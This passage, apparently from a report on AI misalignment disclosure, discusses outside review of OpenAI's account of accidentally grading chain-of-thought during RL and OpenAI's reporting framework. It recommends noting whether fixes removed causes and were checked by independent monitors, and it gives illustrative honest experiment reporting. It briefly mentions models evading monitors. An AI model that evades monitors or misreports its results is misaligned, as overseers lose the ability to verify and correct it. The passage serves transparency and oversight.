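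Outside reviewers can also improve a company's account of its own mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI shared a draft of its analysis of the training accidents and revised it to address Redwood's most important criticisms. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for disclosing misaligned behaviour and came with six reports. Hochberg recommends that reports also specify whether a fix penalised the behaviour or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor confirmed that the fix worked. Reports should leave out details that could help a model evade the monitors.

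A few sentences may be enough to accompany the logs for an ordinary research result. For example, a team might write the following (the figures are illustrative): "The agent ran 100 experiments, of which 14 crashed and six reached the two-hour limit. We gave one idea four hours and reran the baseline for four hours too. The best run improved validation loss by 0.030. Over eight new runs of both methods, the average improvement was 0.012, and on held-out data it was 0.010."
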